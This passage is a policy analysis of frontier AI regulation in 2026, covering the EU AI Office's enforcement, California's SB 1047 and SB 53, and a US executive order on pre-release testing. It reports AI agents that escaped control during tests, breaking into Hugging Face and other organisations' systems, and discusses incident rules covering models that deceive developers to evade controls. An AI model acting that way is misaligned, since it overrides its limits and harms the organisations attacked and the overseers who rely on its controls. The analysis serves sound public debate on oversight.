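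The drafts give some support to the charge. In November 2024 the chairs listed six systemic risks: cyberattacks, biological, chemical and similar weapons, loss of control over a model, automated AI research, manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. By March 2025 they had moved discrimination to a list of further risks for developers to consider, and they no longer listed automated AI research separately. The final code requires every signatory to the safety chapter to assess four named risks, which include neither discrimination nor automated AI research. Developers must still look for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but they have more freedom to decide that one of these does not apply to their model.

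The final code kept the requirement that independent experts evaluate a model with systemic risk, except where the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. Developers could abuse these exceptions, but the Seoul commitments had not required outside evaluation at all.

A change between drafts does not show who caused it. Discrimination often depends on how an employer or a bank uses a model, so the chairs may have had good reasons to treat the risk of discrimination differently from the risk that a model could help build a weapon. Meta's complaint that the code went too far suggests that developers did not get everything they wanted.

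Defenders of the process reply that no regulator could have written the code without the developers. They are probably right on technical matters. In 2024 few people outside these companies had run evaluations on the largest models, and a rule that demanded an impossible test would have been useless. But developers can explain what is possible in meetings that their critics also attend. Their expertise also gives them no special claim to decide how much risk the public should accept, yet the final code leaves them a great deal of power over that decision. Each developer still defines its own acceptable level of risk and justifies it to the AI Office, much as under the Seoul frameworks. The important difference is that officials can now challenge the definition if they understand it well enough.

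### The people available to enforce it

In June 2026 Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office employed more than 140 people. More than 40 of them worked in its AI safety unit, and Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that most of those had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. At the end of July the Commission announced 38 additional staff, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). But The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, published in October, put the total at about 125. The sources may count temporary staff or vacant posts differently, so it is unclear whether the office grew.

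By any of these counts, the safety unit is much smaller than AISI, which has more than a hundred technical staff even though it has no law to enforce. Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the AI Office's staffing falls far short of what the risks require. He also wants the Commission to guarantee the office's independence and political support.

The office can draw on outside help. On 1 June 2026 the Commission appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, mostly academics, for renewable two-year terms. They advise on how to evaluate and classify models, and can alert the AI Office to a systemic risk it has missed. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page lists Bengio and two other experts who helped write the code, Markus Anderljung and Matthias Samwald, as members. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which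 developers had lost control of models. Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, also serves as the office's lead scientific adviser.

The Commission also buys expertise. In 2025 it invited bids for technical work worth about €9 million, including tests for biological and cyber risks. Its own staff still have to judge the contractors' work, as CAISI's staff do, but they must also decide whether a result justifies action against a developer.

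The Commission also wants to examine models itself. In September 2026 it was building secure environments for this and discussing them with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). It did not say which models it would test or when. Until it can run its own tests, the office has to rely largely on documents that developers and their chosen evaluators write.

### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

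The office can demand documents, interview a company's employees, and evaluate a model if the documents are insufficient. If it finds a serious problem, it can require the developer to reduce the risk. In an extreme case, it can restrict the model, withdraw it from the European market or have it recalled. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The percentage is higher for any company with turnover above €500 million.

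In late August the office sent its first binding requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. In one, the office asked developers of some of the most advanced models how they secured these models, monitored them after release and used outside evaluators. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks. Each request must state its legal basis and a deadline, and a company that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks a fine.

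Recent incidents gave these requests some urgency. During tests that summer, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic's models had entered the systems of three organisations. According to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies gave the Commission documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and used its legal powers. AISI has no such powers and could only have repeated its request.

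On 6 November the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the companies had been filing the incident reports the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture of how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them and which had affected Europe. She admitted in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that officials had learned of some cases from the press, and added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. A duty to report cannot produce information that the developer does not have, but it can give the developer a reason to collect it.

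The companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The report relied on anonymous sources, and the Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies. By then it had announced no fines or model restrictions under these rules.

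Any proceedings will have to settle whether the Act covers testing. The Act exempts research and development before a product reaches the market, and Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, found legal experts doubtful about how far the Commission's powers extend when a model escapes during testing. Benifei and three other members of Parliament say the current rules do not apply to the testing phase, but the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, argues that the Act applies from that phase onwards if a developer loses control of a model and this affects the EU's internal market.

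The Commission has a reasonable case, because the duty to assess systemic risks explicitly includes risks from a model's development. Bloomberg's sources said officials could treat the escapes as a failure of risk assessment. The argument is easier to make about a model that a company already sells in Europe than about one it has only used internally. If the critics are right, the law will be weakest when a developer first discovers what a new model can do.

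Politics may restrain the office as much as the law does. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it announced a fine of €890 million against Google under a different law. An anonymous EU official told The New Indian Express that the EU might think twice before using its full powers against American firms because Europe depends on their technology. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a research group that had urged early use of the powers, expected the first three to six months to set the tone for years. By December the office had asked many questions fairly quickly but had not yet shown how it would act on the answers.

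### How the EU got access to Claude Mythos

Anthropic's Mythos models test more directly whether legal power brings information. Anthropic previewed the first in April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations because of its hacking abilities. AISI had no legal right to demand access but had evaluated the model before that limited release, while EU officials had no access to it.

On 11 May Regnier said that the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times without any concrete talks on access. OpenAI had offered access to its new model without being asked, according to tportal's *Bruxelles pregovara s OpenAI-jem i Anthropicom o pristupu AI modelima*. In late May Anthropic proposed to let ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, use Mythos. The two sides then negotiated the terms for months. One question, according to Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos*, was how much of European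 systems Anthropic could see while ENISA used the model.

The American government was another obstacle. StartupCafe's *Anthropic va oferi Uniunii Europene acces la modelul avansat* reports that Washington at first opposed sharing Mythos with other governments. In June it restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful models. The Commission responded that such controls "should not be discriminatory", according to a Euronews headline from 14 June. Washington later eased the restrictions, but the position of foreign institutions remained uncertain.

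On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it. The confirmation came about five months after the first Mythos preview and three months after Anthropic released Mythos 5 to selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). ENISA did not get the newer Mythos 5.1, and neither did AISI, according to a source in Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). ENISA had already received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, by 10 September, according to AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026).

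The law probably did little to secure this access. Anthropic made its offer more than two months before the enforcement powers began, and the Commission attributed the result to "constructive engagement" with the company. There is no report that the Commission used its power to evaluate a model. The approaching start of enforcement in August may have encouraged Anthropic to reach an agreement, but OpenAI had shared its models earlier, under the same law and without a long dispute. The access also went to ENISA, which supports the AI Office with expertise but does not enforce the rules for general-purpose models.

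Virkkunen had said in June that access to models would become mandatory where necessary once the powers took effect. Mandatory access should help with models on sale in Europe, because a developer that refuses can lose its European customers. The threat is much weaker when the developer is not offering the model to the European public, and weaker still when the American government forbids the export, since the Commission can fine a company but cannot authorise it to break American law. The anonymous official admitted in October that regulators in Brussels could face the same delay with the next restricted model.

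## California's frontier AI laws and the dispute over who may regulate

Britain and the European Union are trying to influence developers that mostly work abroad, many of them in California. Governor Gavin Newsom wrote in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. California's legislature has passed two major bills on frontier models: SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024, and SB 53, which he signed a year later. SB 1047 would have asked officials and courts to decide whether a developer had been careful enough. SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish what they do, which is easier for a state without a testing body like AISI.

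### What SB 1047 required

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It passed the Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the encyclopaedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and cost more than $100 million. It also covered some models that a company made by further training an existing one.

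The two main conditions set the same threshold when 10<sup>18</sup> operations cost a dollar. If computing became half as expensive, a developer could carry out 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations before its costs passed $100 million. The cost condition would therefore have raised the threshold as computing got cheaper. This would have spared smaller companies, but it would also have exempted later models even if they were as dangerous as the ones the law first covered.

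The bill required a developer, before training such a model, to secure it against theft, be able to shut down every copy it controlled, and write a safety protocol. The protocol had to describe the developer's tests and the conditions for a shutdown in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the company was following it. The bill also banned a developer from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, or using it for anything except training and evaluation. Critical harm included mass casualties from a biological weapon and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage.

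From 2026 an independent auditor would have checked each developer every year, and the state's Attorney General could have demanded the unredacted report. Developers would also have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have had to identify any customer who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and give their records of these customers to the Attorney General on request. The state could then have learned about a large training run from someone other than the developer.

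The bill would also have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve rules on thresholds and audits. Its members were to include experts in weapons, AI safety and the security of critical infrastructure, and none could have a financial interest in a company the board regulated. The board would have brought some expertise into the state government, but the bill would not have set up a laboratory to test models.

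### The arguments over the bill

Wiener called the bill a "commonsense measure" that codified commitments large AI companies had already made, according to ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025) reports that Elon Musk and prominent AI researchers had supported the bill, while Meta and OpenAI had opposed it.

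Wiener's argument was a good one, since a company that already planned to test its models and stop if they were too dangerous should not have objected to a law requiring it to do so. But the law would have removed the company's freedom to change those plans. For a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could have sought up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for a later violation. If that computing cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million. The Attorney General could also have sought damages and court orders.

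Developers reasonably complained about uncertainty. The bill required them to take "reasonable care", which a court would have judged partly by comparing a developer's protocol with its competitors' protocols. In 2024 researchers had no reliable evaluations for many of the risks, so a developer could not be sure in advance what a court would accept. But courts apply similar standards to doctors and engineers, and the meaning of reasonable care can develop with professional practice. Legislators who do not understand a technology well may do better to set a flexible standard than to prescribe tests that soon become obsolete.

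Developers of open-weight models had a further worry because they cannot recall a model once other people have downloaded it. The bill limited the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled, but the duty to take reasonable care also covered many modified versions. A developer might therefore have had to defend itself in court over a model a stranger had altered.

### Newsom's veto

Newsom objected that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill did not take into account how people used a model, and would have applied strict standards to even basic functions if a large system performed them. He wrote that any framework should be based on empirical evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

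The objection about size is correct, but it supports covering more models, and Newsom's veto left all of them uncovered. He also later signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz criticized the objection about use in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*. He argued that if a developer builds a dangerous model and the state restricts only its uses, nobody can enforce those restrictions on the users or on the model itself. The EU's first draft of the AI Act, which sorted systems by use, had trouble with general-purpose models for a related reason.

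Newsom's request for evidence was more reasonable, because the science of evaluation was immature. He cited the US AI Safety Institute as one body producing such evidence. But that institute, now CAISI, lost much of its ability to inform the public when the White House halted most of its reports in 2026. A state that relies on federal experts can lose their help if the federal government decides to withdraw it.

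Newsom said he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe. Wiener replied that the veto left the companies facing "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", Legal Dive reported.

### The advice to collect evidence first

That same month Newsom sought advice from Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their working group published a draft in March 2025 and its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), on 17 June. Anka Reuel was among the contributors. The group took no position on any particular bill.

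The report's main idea was that the state should make laws that produce evidence. It found that AI companies had no common norms of transparency and disclosed little about their data, safety practices, tests before release and the effects of their models afterwards. It recommended that developers publish this information to standards set by policymakers and that outsiders check it, an approach it summed up as "trust but verify". To make checking possible, it called for legal protection for employees who report dangers and for independent researchers who test models. It also recommended a system for reporting harm after release, so that the state could see where existing regulators had enough power and where they did not.

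Bommasani and colleagues dealt with two of Newsom's objections. They counted simulations, adversarial tests and historical comparisons as evidence, so legislators did not have to wait for people to get hurt. They also described thresholds such as computing power as "often imperfect but necessary", provided the state could update or replace them.

This approach suits a government that understands little of the technology, because thousands of researchers and journalists can read a published document, and some will notice what officials miss. But the documents have limited value if nobody can check them against what happens inside the company. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed the advice on disclosure much more closely than that on verification. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* traces the law to the working group and notes that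 it omits the shutdown requirement and third-party audits included in earlier proposals. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry.

The companies were calmer about SB 53. Anthropic supported the bill in its final stages, and OpenAI and Meta commented approvingly after Newsom signed it, according to Jacobs's *California becomes first state to require AI companies to disclose safety protocols*. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, still opposed the bill because it would make developers spend time on "hypothetical risks".

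### The two bills compared

The table sets the final text of SB 1047 beside the law reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Developers of models that took over 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $100 million to train | Developers of models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with most duties only for those with annual revenue over $500 million |
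| Safety plan | Write one that meets the bill's requirements, publish a redacted copy and follow it | Write one that covers ten topics, publish it and follow it |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban, but the developer publishes a summary of its risk assessment |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone may soon die or suffer serious injury |
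| Whistleblowers | Protects all employees, and contractors and unpaid advisers who work on critical risks | New protections cover only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents |
| Audits | Every year, by an outside auditor | None, but the developer discloses any role outside evaluators had |
| Shutdown | The developer must be able to shut down all copies it controls | No such duty |
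| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30%, plus damages | $1 million per violation |

A regulator needs little technical knowledge to enforce most of SB 53. Anyone can check online whether a developer has published its framework and whether it published a report on a new model by the release date. Enforcing SB 1047's main duty would have required far more expertise. To show that a risk was unreasonable, the Attorney General would have needed people who understood the developer's tests and could explain to a court what a careful competitor would have done.

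Two duties in SB 53 do require this sort of judgement. A large developer must follow its own framework, and it must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. For example, a developer might promise in its framework to add security once a model can help an amateur make a biological weapon. Checking whether the developer kept that promise requires establishing what the model can do. SB 53 gives no state agency the right to examine a model, although the Attorney General could seek internal records in an investigation.

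Still, unlike the White House and Seoul commitments, SB 53 allowed a state to penalise a company for breaking its own safety plan. But a company can protect itself by writing a vague plan, and Stelling and colleagues found that many frameworks were already vague. It can also weaken the plan later if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The penalty is also small, since one million dollars is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to face it.

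The law's protection of employees has a similar weakness. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed which employees qualify. An engineer who trains models but has no responsibility for risk might notice a danger before the safety team does, yet would not get the new protections. General California employment law still protects that engineer for reporting a breach of SB 53, but a model can be dangerous even if its developer has not broken the law.

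### SB 53's first year

Outsiders know little about how SB 53 has worked since it took effect in January 2026. Developers report critical incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, and these reports are exempt from California's public records law. The office does not have to produce its first anonymised summary until January 2027, and until it does, the public cannot tell how many reports it has received, if any.

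The office also receives information that most governments lack. Large developers must send it summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. A model may be used inside a company for months before release, and some models are never released. But developers write the summaries themselves, and SB 53 neither requires the office to employ AI specialists nor gives it the means to repeat the tests.

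The law missed the most important incidents of its first year, including the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. SB 53 counts an event as a critical safety incident in four situations:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them, and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury
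- a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The break-in hurt nobody and did far less than $1 billion in damage. The fourth situation comes closest, but it covers deceiving the developer, not attacking another company. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Wiener considered the gap a mistake.

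SB 1047 would probably have covered the break-in. Its definition of a reportable incident included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, and a critical failure of technical controls, if the event demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. OpenAI might have disputed that the break-in met that last condition. But a duty to report near misses would have been more useful to the state than one that mostly begins after people have died, because officials could still have done something about the cause.

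In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a change that Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* calls a surprising "180". The company wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could break into another organisation's systems, and to strengthen security throughout development. These proposals are specific and would cost OpenAI money, but developers would be monitoring their own models, and neither proposal would give officials a way to examine them.

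Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November to hold it legally responsible for cyberattacks by its agents, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. A failure to report the Hugging Face break-in would be a weak basis for such a case, since SB 53 does not seem to have required a report.

### From disclosure to audits

The incidents led Newsom to revisit much of what he had vetoed. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that on 18 September 2026 he ordered state agencies to recommend ways to require outside evaluators, independent checks on safety frameworks, wider incident reporting and a shutdown mechanism. He had recently signed two laws on auditing. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that SB 813 sets up a framework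 for independent organisations to assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity.

New York and Illinois also have frontier AI laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes these laws and California's as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 also requires annual independent audits of compliance from 2028, according to Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie.

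Private auditors could solve part of a government's staffing problem. An auditing firm can pay market salaries and serve several states at once, so California would not have to build its own AISI. The firm can also spend weeks inside a company. But an auditor that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the developers.

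A compliance audit can also be too narrow. If a company's framework sets a very high threshold for danger, an honest auditor may confirm that the company fully followed the framework while the model remains unsafe. Someone other than the auditor and the developer has to decide whether the threshold is good enough.

The state's November report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, addresses some of these problems. California's Government Operations Agency wrote it with the Office of Emergency Services and four outside advisers. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) lists them as Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich, a former senior adviser to the US AI Safety Institute. The report recommends that the state set the safety standards and license the auditors, with the power to revoke the licence of any auditor that lacks independence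 or technical skill. It also recommends that the state consider assigning auditors to developers, so that a developer could not choose a lenient one.

Auditors would give regulators unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Companies made no such promise in the White House accord. Developers would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours, and the law would protect contractors and former employees who raise concerns.

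If the legislature adopts this plan, California will still need its own experts, because officials who license auditors have to be able to recognise a bad evaluation. The state could check auditors by having a second firm repeat some evaluations, or by planting known faults in a test system to see which firms find them, but someone would have to design these checks and interpret the results. A few good specialists could supervise many auditors, so the state would need fewer people than a full testing body would, but it would need them before it issued the first licence.

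The threat to revoke an auditor's licence is also credible only if another firm can do the work. If only two or three firms can audit frontier models when audits become compulsory, officials will hesitate to exclude one of them.

The most demanding proposal is the emergency shutdown. Officials could order a developer to halt a model at once if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect before a court reviewed it, though the developer could ask for a temporary injunction. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, so they would need to judge the evidence within hours and know whether a smaller step, such as cutting off the model's internet access, would work. A wrong order could interrupt services that hospitals or businesses rely on. The report also recommends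 letting the state limit the use of AI to design more capable AI, which would require the state to distinguish an ordinary programming assistant from a system that is building its successor.

None of this was law at the start of December. According to Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*, Newsom said on 23 November that his administration had drafted the legislation, and he wanted it passed within 30 days, before he left office. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act quickly in January.

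### Who may regulate

The federal government could override any of these laws. In June 2025, as the working group finished its report, Congress was debating a bill that would ban state AI laws for ten years, as Fisher Phillips' *California Unveils Landmark AI Policy Blueprint* noted. The Senate removed the ban in July. Senator Ted Cruz promised to try again and called a patchwork of state standards "cataclysmic".

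President Trump then issued an executive order on 11 December 2025 that called for national AI standards and told the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws in court, according to the Santa Clarita Valley Signal's *Newsom signs order requiring AI companies to prevent misuse* (2026). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needs a court ruling or an act of Congress to override one. SB 53 was still in force a year later. Members of both parties had proposed federal bills requiring audits and evaluations before release, but none had become law.

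Supporters of a single national rule have some strong arguments. Developers offer the same model in every state, so different state definitions and deadlines make them repeat work. This is harder for a small company than for OpenAI. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that even SB 53 could strengthen the largest companies. The federal government also has classified intelligence, weapons laboratories and CAISI, while a state has to build its expertise from very little.

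On the other side, Wiener called it "absurd" for the federal government to do nothing about AI and tell the states to do nothing too, in remarks quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). States can also find out which rules work. SB 53's definition of an incident failed within seven months of taking effect, and by November California had a proposal to fix it. New York and Illinois can learn from that mistake. A premature national law might have imposed the same narrow definition on the whole country, and Congress could take years to change it.

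How much the patchwork of state laws burdens developers depends on what the states require. Three laws that require a published framework and prompt incident reports overlap a good deal, and a company can probably comply with all of them using much the same documents. SB 53 also lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal reporting rule in place of the state's. The law applies the argument for uniformity within California too, by overriding any city or county rules adopted in 2025 or later on how developers manage catastrophic risk.

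The case for a national rule is much stronger when a state can stop a model. If California ordered a San Francisco developer to shut down a system, people in Texas and Germany might lose it too, without having voted for anyone who made the decision. Two states could also set incompatible standards for the same training run. The power to stop a model fits better with a national government, provided that government has the experts to use it and is willing to listen to them.

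Newsom has asked Congress to adopt California's framework or to treat it as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). A national minimum would guarantee some protection everywhere and let states test stricter rules, though developers would still face different rules in different states. A federal law that overrode state laws without replacing their reporting duties would end the compulsory reports California already receives, so governments would know less.

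## Claude Mythos and the US executive order of June 2026

Claude Mythos Preview is an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026 but gave it only to selected organisations. President Trump had repealed the federal reporting rules for frontier models on his first day in office, but eight weeks after the announcement he signed an order inviting developers to let the government examine such models before release. The sequence suggests that governments learn faster from seeing what a model can do than from argument. But the order dealt only with hacking, the ability officials had just seen.

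### What Anthropic showed and to whom

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) claims that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws.

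Outsiders can check a claim like this, and the people who maintain OpenBSD reproduced the crash and repaired the code. It is harder to tell how far ahead of other models Mythos Preview was. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* (2026) reports that Stanislav Fort, founder of the security company AISLE, got eight much smaller models to detect one of the flaws Anthropic had presented as a frontier discovery. Detecting one known flaw is much easier than finding thousands of new ones, and AISI's tests that spring supported the view that Mythos Preview was exceptional. But a minister with no experts would have had trouble choosing between Fort's account and Anthropic's.

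Anthropic's announcement mentions only "ongoing discussions" with American officials. The Next Web reports that the company briefed the Commerce Department, senior federal officials and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks, before the announcement. The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects classified systems, received access to the model. Forecast International's *Anthropic’s “Mythos” Strikes Fear in the Hearts of Cyber Defenders* (2026) also lists CAISI among those reportedly briefed. Jack Clark, who had argued in 2021 that governments should measure AI for themselves, confirmed that the administration knew about the model. "Our position is the government has to know about this stuff," he said, as quoted in Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about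 Mythos AI model* (2026).

The government learned about Mythos early because Anthropic chose to tell it. After Biden's order was revoked, no federal rule required developers to report a new model's abilities, so another company could have told the government nothing.

### From announcement to order

The administration had spent its first 15 months removing constraints on AI. Weeks after Trump repealed Biden's order, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future would be won "by building" and not "by hand-wringing about safety", according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Later orders promoted AI education and technology exports and directed agencies to challenge state laws, according to a list by the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026).

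| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | 0 |
| 4 May | The New York Times reports that the White House is considering oversight of new models | 27 |
| 21 May | Trump calls off the signing of an order | 44 |
| 2 June | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 | 56 |
| 3 August | The White House says that the testing framework is final | 118 |
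| 10 September | The framework is still unpublished | 156 |
| 3 December | Officials set dates for the separate White House accord, with no sign of a published framework | 240 |

The first reports of a change in policy came remarkably soon, 27 days after the announcement. Biden's order came about 11 months after ChatGPT. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, it roughly doubles in the 118 days to a finished framework. However, a president can sign an order without Congress, so this speed is not comparable to that of passing a law like the EU's AI Act.

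Mythos probably caused much of the change. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that it had worked with the government for ten weeks on the approach behind the order, so the work began about 21 April, two weeks after the announcement. According to Axios, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos's abilities by early May, so officials could not treat Mythos as a single company's problem. However, a source in Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) said that a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of AI used by public bodies predated Mythos. That plan covered only the government's own purchases, not the release of models to everyone else.

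Earlier arguments had also contributed. Axios noted that many of the ideas under discussion in May had already been in Biden's order. That order had also led to the creation of CAISI, which is partly why the government had an office to brief in April. The demonstration persuaded officials who had dismissed the arguments, and they then borrowed policies from the people who had made those arguments.

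On 21 May, Trump postponed signing the executive order while technology executives were already travelling to Washington for the ceremony (Fortune, 2026). He told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it". Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, an investor who had been the White House's AI adviser, had all spoken to him in the preceding hours. An anonymous source in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) called the order "just something doomers wanted". OpenAI reportedly supported it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump delays AI executive order after tech industry pushback* (2026).

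Trump signed an order 12 days later. Politico found that the original draft had asked developers for access up to 90 days before release. The signed text cut this to 30 days (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The lobbying may explain the cut, but it is unclear when officials made it.

### How the order works

The text in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) sets up a voluntary process:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA lead work on a classified set of tests for hacking ability and on the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
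2. A developer that wants to take part asks whether its model, which may still be in development, reaches the threshold. The NSA's director decides after consulting other officials.
3. The developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that organisations such as power companies can repair their systems first.

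The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer could offer three days and still take part. AISI's deepest tests need several weeks. The period ends when trusted partners receive the model, and the order sets no minimum time between that date and public release.

The American tests measure a dangerous ability directly, unlike the EU's computing threshold, but nobody outside the process can tell whether they measure it well.

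Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing or clearance of new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies the resulting gaps: major developers may decline to take part, officials may define covered models too narrowly, or the review may be too short to find the risks. The order also provided no new money. It directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse where companies and agencies coordinate repairs to software flaws, but the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for one.

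### One official's threshold

In October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. If the tests are badly designed, no qualified outsider is in a position to notice. The objection slightly overstates the director's role in setting the standard, because the order also has the Treasury and CISA help develop the tests. But the director makes the final decision on each model and only has to consult the others.

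The federation wants the Pentagon to appoint outside assessors from federally funded research and development centres, which are laboratories that work for the government under long-term agreements. Its examples include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Agencies with security clearance would still make the final decision. The federation concedes that this extra step would take time and money, but says the centres already have Pentagon contracts, secure buildings and suitable staff. It also wants NIST to publish the criteria for trusted partners, since early access to a powerful model is valuable and nobody knows how a company qualifies.

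The proposed assessors would not depend on developers for money, which removes one source of pressure. They would still depend on the Pentagon, which includes the NSA. A laboratory might hesitate to tell an important client that the client's tests are poor. Even so, a second competent team would catch some mistakes the first missed, and could do so without publishing anything.

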